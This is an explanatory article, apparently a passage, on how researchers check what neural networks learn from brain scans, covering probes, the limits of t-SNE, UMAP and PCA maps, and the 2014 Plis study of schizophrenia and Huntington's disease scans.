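# Checking what a neural network learned from brain scans: two-dimensional maps of hidden representations and their limits

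## What is there to check when nobody can read the input?

Researchers train neural networks on brain scans to predict a diagnosis, estimate a person's age, or look for patterns that nobody has described yet. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs fit a set of examples. People can often find out what a network learned from photographs by looking at them, but looking helps much less with brain scans. Researchers often draw a two-dimensional map instead, with one dot per scan, on which scans with similar values inside the network should land near each other. If the dots group by diagnosis or disease severity, researchers take this as a sign that the network learned something about the brain. How good a sign it is depends on what went into the network and on what "learned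 something" means.

### Brain volumes and the sites they come from

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records the head in three dimensions. A computer stores the result, called a brain volume, as a grid of small cells, or voxels, each with one number for its intensity. A five-minute scan in UK Biobank, a large British health study, yields 208 × 256 × 256 voxels, each 1 mm wide, according to the paper *Amplitudes of resting-state functional networks*. That is about 13.6 million numbers, which a person normally views one slice at a time.

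Structural MRI records one still volume per session, showing anatomy. Functional MRI scans the same head repeatedly at lower resolution to track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve cell activity. In the UK Biobank version, a person lies still and looks at a cross for six minutes while the scanner records 490 volumes of 88 × 88 × 64 voxels, or about 243 million numbers. Researchers often reduce these numbers to functional connectivity, the correlations over time between the signals of different brain regions.

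A dot on a map usually represents one person in a structural study, but in a functional study it may represent a single moment, and hundreds of dots may share one person and one diagnosis. *Deep learning for neuroimaging* (Plis, Hjelm and colleagues, 2014) was an early application of deep networks to both kinds of scan. It used structural scans to test whether extra layers improve classification, because each structural session has one volume and one label.

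MRI intensities have no fixed unit, so the same tissue can look brighter on one scanner than on another. Volumes also differ in orientation, voxel spacing and how much of the head they cover. Researchers therefore preprocess scans before training. In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) prepared 20,000 brain volumes at eight levels of preprocessing and tried to train the same network design on each version. At the two lightest levels, which left the intensities raw or nearly so, training failed numerically before the first pass through the data was complete.

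Much of the variation follows the site, meaning the centre that made the scan. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) uses the word for everything a centre contributes: its scanner, its settings and the people it recruited. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of functional scans from nine sites. Scan times ranged from five to ten minutes, and participants closed their eyes at one site but looked at a fixed point at the others. All 49 participants with autism came from a single site, so a pattern that identifies that site also partly identifies the diagnosis.

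To separate the effects of equipment from those of participants, the team sent nine healthy men to 12 sites for 411 scan sessions. Because the sites scanned the same men, systematic differences between sites had to come from the measurement. Yamashita and colleagues combined the two data sets and estimated that measurement and recruitment each shifted functional connectivity at least as much as the psychiatric disorders did.

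### From voxels to representations

A network takes in the voxel intensities as a long list, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Its first layer consists of hidden units, "hidden" meaning only that they are neither input nor output. Each unit multiplies every intensity by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function *f*:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + … + *W*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ + *b*ᵢ)

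The result, *h*ᵢ, is the activation of unit *i*. Each later layer does the same to the activations of the layer below it. For structural scans, Plis and colleagues fed 60,465 voxels of grey matter into layers of 50, 50 and 100 units. Newer designs slide small filters across the volume or first cut it into blocks, but researchers can still extract one list of numbers per scan from them.

A representation is the list of numbers, called activations, that a network produces at one chosen layer for one input. The network of Pang and colleagues turns a volume of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels, about 7 million numbers, into a list of 768. Rahbar recorded activations at five depths in networks and got lists of 48, 96, 192, 384 and 768 numbers for each person. Each layer represents the same scan differently, so a finding about one layer may not hold at the next.

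A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so any two scans have a distance between them. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about networks trained on photographs, treats single units as the axes of such a space and combinations of units as directions in it. Other axes can describe the same points. For example, if two units have activations 3 and 1, we can record their sum and difference, 4 and 2, instead. This loses no information, because we can calculate the original activations from the sum and difference. A representation's feature basis is the set of axes somebody chooses to write it in. A feature is one unit, or one direction, that somebody takes to stand for a property of the input.

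### Why looking works for photographs

When the inputs are photographs, there are several ways to see what a unit responds to. One can collect the photographs that activate it most strongly, or start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until the unit's activation is high. *Feature Visualization* applies both methods to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For one unit, the adjusted image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of adjusted images included some without eyes, so fur texture became the better guess. Real photographs broadly confirmed it, and they included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. Another unit responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. That combination is puzzling, but a person can still recognise what the images show.

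Every step there depends on a viewer who knows what fur, eyes and cars look like. The same viewer can judge a generative image network by whether its faces have the right number of eyes. They can also look at the pictures whose representations are nearest to a given one and see at a glance that they all show elephants.

The adjusted images need such a viewer more than the others do. Without constraints, the procedure produces noisy patterns that activate the unit but don't look like anything. Researchers add constraints until the images look natural. The strongest constraints use a second model trained on real images, and it can then be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the constraint.

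Viewers don't know brain volumes well enough to judge by eye what a network has learned from them. Plis and colleagues worked with a generative network, so they could examine its samples as well as its hidden activations. They reported that neither gave a sense of whether the model had learned anything useful, because MRI images, unlike natural ones, "do not look very intuitive".

Doctors read brain scans every day, and for a brain tumour a researcher can check a network's outline against an expert's. This kind of check is harder for conditions that leave faint traces spread over the whole brain. *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes that separate normal ageing from early cognitive impairment as subtle, and Parkinson's disease as having few structural correlates on the scans used. Nobody can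 look at scans that sit next to each other on the map and see that they all belong to people with early Parkinson's disease.

A network's depth also affects what can be checked. A first-layer unit has one weight per voxel, so its weights form a brain-shaped picture. Plis and colleagues trained a single-layer network with 64 hidden units on functional scans. They set aside the pictures that probably reflected white matter, fluid-filled spaces or artefacts such as head motion, and could match the rest to brain regions. A third-layer unit has weights on other units instead of voxels, so its weights don't form such a picture.

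### Three claims that "meaningful" can cover

Calling a representation meaningful may mean that some property can be predicted from it, that similar scans lie close together in it, or that its individual features stand for something. These claims require different evidence, so they need separate names.

The **prediction claim** is that one can predict some property of the scan or the person from the representation. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the representations while the network's weights stay fixed. They then score the probe on people left out of the probe's training. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts yes if the sum is above a threshold.

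*BrainG3N* (2026), which presents a network for analysing and generating brain volumes, reports linear probes that estimate age with an average error of 4.43 years. Its probe for IDH mutation, a genetic change in some brain tumours, reached an AUC of 0.937. The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues, using small classifiers on a frozen network, got lower AUCs for other conditions, with 0.850 for Alzheimer's disease against normal cognition, 0.745 for autism and 0.610 for Parkinson's disease. Rahbar points out that a probe shows how well a property can be predicted without showing why.

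The **closeness claim** is that scans alike in some relevant way lie near each other in the space of representations. Pang and colleagues tested this for age in people between 2 and 39. They estimated each person's age from the ages of the people with the nearest representations, giving more weight to the nearer ones. With their best network, the estimates were off by 2.47 years on average. Plis and colleagues made a closeness claim about Huntington's disease, a hereditary brain disorder, when their map showed patients' scans lined up by severity.

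The **feature claim** is that a single feature stands for a property one can name. The hidden units that Plis and colleagues labelled as brain regions are a modest example, since the label rests on where a unit's weights lie. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of networks. They require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept, and that raising or suppressing it change the network's behaviour where that concept is involved. They add that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. A feature that stands for such a concept could matter a great deal to the computation and still fail the feature claim, which requires a property one can name.

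### Why good classification is not enough

Studies most often report classification scores, but a high score does not guarantee that closeness between cases or any single feature is meaningful. Pang and colleagues' results for IDH mutation illustrate the problem. They took frozen representations of 495 tumour cases from their own network and five published ones. For each network, they used AUC to score a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by a vote among the most similar cases.

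| Network | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Best network of Pang and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| MRI-Core | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| MedicalNet | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| GenBrain | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| RadFM | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| BrainIAC | 0.75 | 0.70 |

GenBrain is clearly better than BrainIAC on the probe, but it is the worst of the six on the neighbour search and not far above guessing. The mutation can be predicted from GenBrain's representations, even though tumours with the mutation do not sit together. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, because every unit was rescaled to the same spread for the probe but not for the neighbour search. Rescaling helps the probe wherever the relevant units vary little.

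Small variation is also the most likely general explanation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two unrelated properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It classified both perfectly on new inputs, yet in the last layer before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the representations and the complicated one for about 5%.

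That imbalance also affects distances, because the average squared distance between two randomly chosen representations is twice their total variance. The complicated property contributes only about a twentieth of that average, so a search for neighbours will mostly return inputs that match on other properties. The probe can still detect the complicated property, because it can put a large weight on a direction that varies little. The inputs in this experiment were artificial strings of zeros and ones, which are very different from brain volumes, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in the larger kinds of network that researchers use for images. In a brain-scan network, the site could well account for most of the variance.

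The claim about neighbours does imply the claim about prediction, because if a scan's neighbours usually share its diagnosis, a vote among them predicts the diagnosis.

Claims about single features are even further from what a probe measures. A linear probe adds up contributions from all the units, and its output does not depend on the feature basis. In the earlier example, the two units have activations 3 and 1, so a probe that reads only the first returns 3. If we describe the same scan by the sum and difference of those activations, 4 and 2, a probe that adds half of each also returns 3. The two probes agree on every scan and are therefore equally accurate, although the property lies on one axis in the first description and is spread over two in the second. A claim about a feature is a claim about a particular axis, and an accuracy score gives no reason to prefer either set of axes.

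Picking out the units that encode the property doesn't support the claim either. In the experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, most units followed the simple property, and even in units with information about the complicated one, the simple one tended to explain more of the activity. Labeling such a unit by its strongest responses would probably give it a wrong label, or at best an incomplete one.

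Probes also have a more practical limit. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, points out that the researcher must decide beforehand which property to look for. A probe for schizophrenia will never find a subgroup of patients that nobody has labelled. Researchers can draw a map without making that decision, because the methods most of them use, t-SNE and UMAP, place the dots without labels. They need labels only to colour the dots afterwards.

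## How is a two-dimensional map of a representation made?

An analyst starts with a trained network, a set of scans and a chosen layer. The analyst freezes the network's weights, runs every scan through it, and stores that layer's representations in a table with one row per scan. A program then calculates the distances between rows and uses them to place a dot for each scan on a plane. Finally, the analyst colours the dots by diagnosis, age, site or another known property.

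Groups on a map are stronger evidence about the data when labels are used only to colour the dots. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits and used the known digits only to pick the colours. The ten digits separated almost perfectly, and since the labels had not affected where the dots were placed, the separation was evidence about the images. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes some methods that do use labels to place the dots. If an analyst gives such a method the diagnoses, scans will group by diagnosis partly because the method used the diagnoses to place them.

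### Choices before the drawing

At many layers, a network produces a small three-dimensional grid of numbers for each filter, so the analyst must choose which numbers to use as the representation. Keeping every grid in full gives a very long list. Averaging each grid gives one number per filter but loses the information about where in the brain the filter responded.

The next choice is how to measure distance. The usual measure, Euclidean distance, is the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of activations. A unit whose activations range over hundreds affects this distance far more than a unit that ranges between 0 and 1. Rescaling every unit to the same spread prevents this, but it also magnifies units that vary only through noise. Cosine distance compares the proportions between activations and ignores their overall size. Two scans with activations (3, 1) and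 (6, 2) are about 3.2 apart by Euclidean distance and 0 apart by cosine distance.

Many analysts also shorten the lists first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the representations vary most. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 dimensions this way, to save computing time and suppress noise. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, kept 50 dimensions for their data on gene activity in cells and found that the step made little difference to the maps. De Bodt and colleagues warn that PCA can matter when it discards a large share of the variance. It could then remove a property that varies little, like the complicated one in the experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, before the map is made.

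The program uses the distances to find each scan's nearest neighbours, the *k* scans with the closest representations. A scan may not be among the nearest neighbours of its own neighbour. For example, an unusual scan far from all the others still has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour probably has many scans closer to it. Each scan also has nearest neighbours on the finished map, the scans whose dots are closest to its own, and these can differ a good deal from the first set.

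### t-SNE: from distances to probabilities

The name t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The method first turns each scan's distances to all the other scans into probabilities that add up to 1. For scan *i*, the probability assigned to scan *j* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two representations, and the sum runs over every scan *k* except *i*. Each scan has its own width *σ*ᵢ, which controls how quickly the probability falls with distance.

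Suppose there are only three scans besides scan A, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from it, and A's width makes 2*σ*² equal to 1. The exponentials e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻⁴ add up to about 0.52, and dividing each one by that total gives A's row of probabilities.

| Scan | Squared distance from A | exp(−squared distance) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 |
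| D | 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

D is only twice as far from A as B is, but its probability is about a twentieth of B's.

The analyst does not set the widths directly. Instead, the analyst picks one number for the whole map, the perplexity, and the program searches for the width that gives each row that perplexity. It is defined as

perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*)

*H* is the entropy of the row in bits, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If a row gives equal probability to ten scans and none to the rest, its perplexity is exactly 10, so we can read perplexity as an effective number of neighbours. For A's row, *H* is about 1.03 and the perplexity is about 2. Doubling 2*σ*² to 2 would flatten the row to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 and raise the perplexity to about 2.6.

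A scan in a sparse region might have three neighbours at squared distances of 100, 200 and 400. To reach the same perplexity, the program sets 2*σ*² to 100, and the row again comes out as 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. This step removes the overall scale of the distances, so a loose group and a tight group can look equally tight on the map. A map can also show clear groups when the data barely group at all, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

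Advice differs on how much the choice of perplexity matters. Van der Maaten and Hinton call t-SNE fairly robust to it and give 5 to 50 as the typical range. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used program with a default of 30, different values can give significantly different results. Kobak and Berens saw both outcomes in a data set of 23,822 mouse brain cells. Perplexities of 20, 50 and 80 gave similar maps, but 238, or 1% of the sample, pulled related cell types together and blurred the finer detail. The size of the data set also matters, because an effective neighbourhood of 30 scans is a tiny fraction of a study with 20,000 but nearly a third of a study with 100.

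The rows are still one-sided, because A may give B a high probability while B gives A a low one. The method therefore combines the two into a single value for the pair:

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

where *n* is the number of scans. These values, called *P*, add up to 1 over the whole table. Every scan's own row contributes a total of 1/2*n*, so even an outlier that no other scan has as a neighbour keeps some influence on where its dot goes.

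### t-SNE: placing the dots

The program also needs a measure of similarity on the map. If the dots for scans *i* and *j* are a distance *D*ᵢⱼ apart, their similarity is

*q*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ₖₗ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *D*ᵢⱼ²)

The sum runs over all pairs, so these values, called *Q*, also add up to 1. The function *w* comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives the method the "t" in its name. This function has heavy tails, meaning that at large distances it falls much more slowly than the exponential in *P*.

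The heavy tails compensate for the limited space on a two-dimensional map. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat page only three can. A map that keeps close neighbours at the right distance therefore has too little space for moderately distant points. In the older version of the method, which used the exponential for both the original space and the map, many weak attractions pulled these points together in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

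A's row in the table shows how the heavy tails help. B, C and D are at distances of 1, 1.4 and 2 from A in the representation. If we ignore the division by totals, *w* equals their exponentials at map distances of about 1.3, 2.5 and 7.3. The step from C to D is therefore much longer on the map than in the representation. This opens gaps between groups, but it also means that a wide gap on the map does not show a proportionally large difference between scans.

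The program then moves the dots to make *Q* as similar to *P* as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

*C* is zero when the two tables match and positive otherwise. It increases more when the map separates true neighbours than when it puts dissimilar points close together. For example, if a pair has *p* = 0.01 and the map puts the dots so far apart that *q* = 0.001, the pair adds about 0.023 to the total. If instead *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, the pair's own term is about −0.002. This error still increases *C* slightly, because the *q* values must add up to 1 and the excess here leaves less for other pairs.

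Kobak and Berens rewrite the same quantity in a way that shows the forces on the dots:

*C* = constant − Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log *w*ᵢⱼ + log Σ *w*ᵢⱼ

The middle term gets smaller when dots with a high *p* move together, so neighbours attract each other. The last term gets smaller when dots spread out, and it doesn't contain *p*, so every pair of dots repels. At each step the program calculates the combined force on each dot and moves it a little in that direction. Two dots move towards each other if *p* is larger than *q*, and apart if it is smaller.

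This procedure can get stuck in an arrangement that no small move improves, even though a better one exists. Early exaggeration makes that less likely. For the first part of the run, the program multiplies every *p* by a constant, so attraction outweighs repulsion. Related dots gather into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can still move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for 50 steps, and the usual default is now 12 for 250 steps.

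The starting position matters even more for the overall layout. The original method started from a tiny random cloud of dots. Kobak and Berens tested this on artificial data with 15 groups that belonged to three larger classes. The map showed the 15 groups correctly, but the positions of isolated groups depended mostly on the random start. Starting from a PCA map instead preserved much more of the large-scale arrangement and kept just as many close neighbours together. Scikit-learn has since made the PCA start its default.

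Analysts can also run the program several times and keep the best result. In *An evaluation of how connectopic mapping reveals visual field maps in V1*, a study of the brain's primary visual area, researchers started from PCA, tuned the perplexity and the step size, ran t-SNE five times, and kept the map with the lowest KL divergence. This rule is reasonable because the KL divergence doesn't depend on the colours. Picking the run in which the colours separate best would let the labels influence the choice of map.

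### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced the main alternative, uniform manifold approximation and projection. It starts by linking each scan to its *k* nearest neighbours. The default is 15, according to umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*, the documentation of the standard program. Each link gets a weight of

exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − *ρ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)

where *ρ*ᵢ is the distance from scan *i* to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses *σ*ᵢ so that the scan's weights add up to log₂ *k*. For scan A, with *k* = 3 and distances of 1, 1.41 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.44 and 0.14. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, and scans outside the nearest *k* get no link. If two scans give each other weights *u* and *v*, the program merges them into *u* + *v* − *uv*. The result is a network of weighted links, called the neighbour graph.

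The program first uses the graph to calculate starting positions that put linked scans near each other. It then picks links at random, choosing heavier ones more often, and pulls the two dots of each link closer together. After each pull, it picks a few other dots at random, five by default, and pushes one of the two linked dots away from them. The moves shrink towards zero over the run. The min_dist setting controls how tightly dots can pack, and McInnes and colleagues describe it as "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

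McInnes and colleagues presented this procedure as a way to minimise a particular loss. Write *μ* for a pair's weight in the graph and *ν* for its similarity on the map, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with distance. Leaving out a part that does not depend on the map, the stated loss is

−Σ [*μ* log *ν* + (1 − *μ*) log(1 − *ν*)]

The first term of the loss pulls linked dots together, and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. The loss for any single pair of dots is lowest when *ν* equals *μ*, so the ideal map would reproduce every weight.

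Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that the program minimises something else. Most pairs of scans have no link, so the stated loss gives their repulsion a weight of 1. But the program pushes only a handful of randomly drawn dots per pull, and any given pair rarely comes up. On average, the weight of the repulsion between *i* and *j* is

*r* = (*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ)*m* / 2*n*

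where *d*ᵢ is now the total weight of scan *i*'s links, *m* is the number of dots drawn per pull, and *n* is the number of scans. With 15 neighbours, *d*ᵢ is usually close to log₂ 15, or 3.9. For 1,000 scans and *m* = 5, that makes *r* about 0.02. In data on worm cells, Damrich and Hamprecht found that the repulsion should have averaged 0.9999 under the stated loss and was never above 0.0043 in practice.

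Such weak repulsion changes the target similarity for a pair from *μ* to *μ* / (*μ* + *r*). With *r* = 0.02, weights of 1, 0.44 and 0.14 become targets of about 0.98, 0.96 and 0.88, while a weight of 0 stays at 0. The graded weights therefore come close to a yes-or-no list of which points are linked. Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on the worm cells by reversing the weights, so that each cell's most distant neighbour got the heaviest link. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

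Many brain-imaging studies are smaller than this. With 200 scans, *r* is about 0.1 and a weight of 0.14 gives a target of 0.59, so the weights keep more of their influence. McInnes and colleagues advise care below 500 points for a different reason: the approximations that make the program fast can give poor maps.

The weak repulsion also explains why UMAP draws such compact shapes. Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points that already formed a broad ring on a plane, using the points' original positions as the starting layout. UMAP narrowed the ring's band almost to a line.

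Even the true loss does not fully determine the map, because the program moves dots one after another and later moves depend on earlier ones. In *ibUMAP*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) kept the graph and starting positions fixed but made the program apply each round of moves all at once. The maps then preserved fewer nearest neighbours in 57 of 59 data sets.

McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP captures more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE does. The starting positions probably explain most of the difference. *Statistical embedding* (2021), a review, describes experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP with a random start did as badly as t-SNE with a random start, and t-SNE with a PCA start did as well as UMAP with its usual one. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the later moves cannot recover a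 large-scale arrangement missing at the start, because they work link by link.

### PCA as a map

PCA can also draw the map itself, without using neighbours or random moves. It finds the direction in the space of representations along which the scans vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most. A scan's two coordinates are its positions along these directions. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' activations, with each unit's average subtracted first, so the analyst can look up how much each unit contributes.

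A PCA map is easier to read than a t-SNE or UMAP map because its axes are defined, and the analyst can report how much of the total variance each one covers. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no individual meaning, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving them unlabeled. PCA also flattens the space without stretching it, so two dots can be closer together than their representations are but never further apart. A gap on a PCA map is therefore real, but dots that overlap may be far apart in a direction the map leaves out.

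How much a PCA map leaves out varies widely. In examples from de Bodt and colleagues, the first two directions covered 49.1% of the variance for mouse brain cells but only 5.8% for human genomes. The example most like a brain-scan network used 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 768 numbers. The first two directions covered 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA map was a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP showed clear groups for topics such as mathematics and video games.

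On the artificial data with 15 groups, t-SNE with its default settings kept 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, and PCA kept almost none. But PCA preserved the order of distances better, with a rank correlation between map distances and data distances of 0.85, compared with 0.51 for t-SNE. This difference is a reason to draw both maps. The choice of method matters most for points that fall between groups. On the maps of human genomes, PCA put people of mixed ancestry between the groups their ancestors came from, whereas t-SNE and UMAP can put such a person inside one group. An analyst using t-SNE or UMAP could similarly miss a gradual progression from health to disease.

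PCA can also place a new scan on an existing map by applying the same weights to the scan's activations. Standard t-SNE has no formula for this, because it calculates positions only for the scans it started with. Kobak and Berens instead find the new point's ten nearest neighbours in the original data and place it at the median of their map positions.

### What the methods receive

An analyst could draw the map using only the distances between representations, without the brain volumes, the network or the representations themselves. Scikit-learn's t-SNE program accepts a table of distances in place of the data, and umap-learn accepts a precomputed list of neighbours. A PCA map can also be drawn from distances, because a related method called classical scaling recovers the same dot positions from Euclidean distances alone.

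None of these methods uses any information about what a unit responds to. If the analyst shuffles the 768 units of a representation in the same way for every scan, all the distances stay the same, and so does what the map can show. McInnes and colleagues point out that UMAP has no counterpart to PCA's list of unit weights because it works from distances between observations. Even PCA's list shows only how strongly each unit contributes to an axis, not what in the brain makes the unit active.

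Two scans may have close representations because both brains have lost tissue in the same place or because both scans came from the same scanner. In both cases the table of distances contains a single small number, so it doesn't show why the scans are similar.

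## How did the 2014 study of schizophrenia and Huntington disease scans use a map?

When a network had one hidden layer, Plis and colleagues could compare its units with known answers in simulated scans and with an established method's results in real scans. Neither comparison was possible for deeper networks, so they mapped those networks' representations with a method they designed for the purpose. They released a preprint in December 2013 and a journal version in August 2014. They drew different conclusions about network depth from the classification scores in the two versions, but described the maps in almost the same words.

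### A layer that needed no map

The one-layer network was a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which learns how likely different brain volumes are. It has one visible unit per voxel and a much smaller set of hidden units. Weights connect voxels to hidden units, but no weights connect two voxels or two hidden units, which is the restriction in the name. Every combination of voxel intensities *v* and activations *h* has a number called its energy. With all voxels rescaled to the same spread, the standard formula is

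*E*(*v*, *h*) = ½ Σⱼ (*v*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)² − Σᵢⱼ *h*ᵢ*W*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ − Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

where training sets the weights *W* and the constants *a* and *b*. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−*E*), so low energy means high probability. For a given set of activations, the energy is lowest when each voxel *j* equals *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*W*ᵢⱼ. The most likely volume is therefore a base volume plus the weights of every active unit, laid out as a picture of the brain. This makes a unit's weights easy to interpret, because they are the pattern that the unit adds.

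Signals in functional scans rise above and fall below a baseline. A hidden unit that can only be 0 or 1 can add its pattern but not subtract it, so an RBM with such units needs two to represent one brain region. Plis and colleagues avoided these duplicates by using units with values of −1 or 1.

Training makes the real volumes more likely. The exact adjustment would require an average over every possible volume, so the team used a shortcut called contrastive divergence. The program calculates activations from a real volume, reconstructs the volume from them, and calculates activations again from the reconstruction. It then changes the weights to make the real volume more likely relative to the reconstruction. L1 regularisation also shrinks every weight by a small fixed amount at each step. Most weights end up at or near zero, leaving compact patterns.

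The team made simulated scans from known patterns, mixing 27 spatial patterns and adding noise to produce 128 flat images for each of 20 artificial people. They trained an RBM with 64 hidden units on these images and paired the patterns with units so that the total correlation was as high as possible. They did the same for four other methods, including independent component analysis (ICA), which brain-imaging researchers already trusted for finding such patterns. ICA splits functional scans into spatial patterns that are as statistically independent as possible, each with a time course showing how strongly it was present at each moment.

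The RBM and ICA did best overall. When the team varied how much the patterns overlapped, ICA recovered the patterns slightly better, while the RBM recovered their time courses slightly better. In the preprint, Plis and colleagues also counted failed matches, where the best correlation with a true pattern was about 0.3 or less. The RBM averaged 1.87 failed matches and ICA averaged 1.01.

The true patterns in real scans are unknown, so Plis and colleagues compared the RBM's patterns with ICA's. Twenty-eight healthy people listened for a rare target sound while a scanner recorded 249 volumes of each person. The RBM's patterns resembled ICA's but were sharper and more compact. The researchers acknowledge that this is a subjective judgement, and they had chosen the strength of the L1 regularisation partly because it made the patterns smaller. The sharpness is therefore a weak reason to prefer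 the RBM.

They also correlated the patterns' time courses and measured how cleanly the correlations fell into blocks, a property called modularity. Modularity averaged 0.40 for the RBM and 0.35 for ICA, a difference far too consistent across people to be due to chance. But the RBM overestimated strong correlations, which could make the blocks look more distinct than they are.

The similarity between the two sets of patterns is better evidence than either of these differences. ICA applies its weights across time, while the RBM applies them across space. The methods are not wholly independent checks, since Plis and colleagues note that L1 regularisation makes an RBM behave more like some versions of ICA. Still, a researcher can see whether two pictures of the same brain region match.

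### Why deeper layers needed something else

A deep belief network is a stack of RBMs. The review *Advances in functional magnetic resonance imaging-based brain function mapping* explains that the outputs of one RBM serve as the inputs of the next. The first layer learns patterns of voxels, and the second learns patterns of first-layer units. ICA finds only one layer of patterns, so it provides no equivalent to compare with a third-layer unit. The simulated scans also had only one layer of patterns.

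A single brain picture cannot fully show how a third-layer unit responds to a scan. Between layers, the network passes each sum through a curve that flattens at both ends, so the effect of one voxel on the unit depends on the other voxels. Multiplying the weights of all three layers would produce a picture, but it would leave out this dependence. Researchers can also run a deep belief network in reverse, fixing some hidden units and generating volumes from them. Plis and colleagues consider this a useful way to investigate features, but they did not use it for their deep networks, and they found generated MRI volumes uninformative to look at.

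That left classification scores, which they considered incomplete, and maps.

Deep belief networks usually learn in two stages. Pre-training adjusts each layer as an RBM, without labels. Fine-tuning then adds an output layer for the diagnosis and adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors. According to the caption to the team's training diagram, they mixed these stages by pre-training each deeper layer on the outputs of layers that they had already fine-tuned. The diagnoses, which the colours on their maps also show, therefore indirectly affected even the pre-training.

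### A map that does as little as possible

Plis and colleagues avoided t-SNE because its own algorithm does much to preserve the structure of the data. If a t-SNE map looked good, they argued, it would be hard to tell whether the network or t-SNE was responsible. They wanted a method with one simple, explicit rule, so that any clear grouping would have to come from the representations.

The 2014 study adapted a general problem solver from *Divide and concur* (Gravel and Elser, 2008). The solver was designed for problems with many constraints that are easy to satisfy separately but hard to satisfy together, such as packing disks into a square without overlaps. It makes a copy of each unknown, called a replica, for every constraint that involves it. A divide step changes the replicas to satisfy each constraint on its own, ignoring any conflicts. A concur step then resolves the conflicts by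 replacing all the replicas of an unknown with their average.

The unknowns are the positions of the dots on the map. Each scan has one constraint, that its *k* nearest neighbours by representation should also be near it on the map. With *n* scans there are *n* constraints, so each dot has *n* replicas. In the divide step, the program takes each scan in turn and moves the replicas of its neighbours towards it, each by an amount proportional to the distance between the two scans' representations.

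Suppose three scans lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 4 and C at 10, and *k* is 1. A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, and C's nearest neighbour is B. The representations of B and C are twice as far apart as those of A and B, so suppose the move is 2 for B and C and 1 for A and B. A's constraint moves its replica of B from 4 to 3. C's constraint moves its replica of B from 4 to 6. B's own constraint leaves B at 4 and moves its replica of A from 0 to 1. The concur step then puts B at the average of 3, 4 and 6, which is about 4.3, and A at the average of 0, 1 and 0, which is about 0.3. C stays at 10.

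An algorithm that only alternates the two steps can get stuck. For example, an unknown might have two replicas, both at 2, when the nearest values that satisfy the constraints are 3 for one replica and 1 for the other. The divide step moves the replicas to 3 and 1, the concur step returns both to 2, and the cycle repeats.
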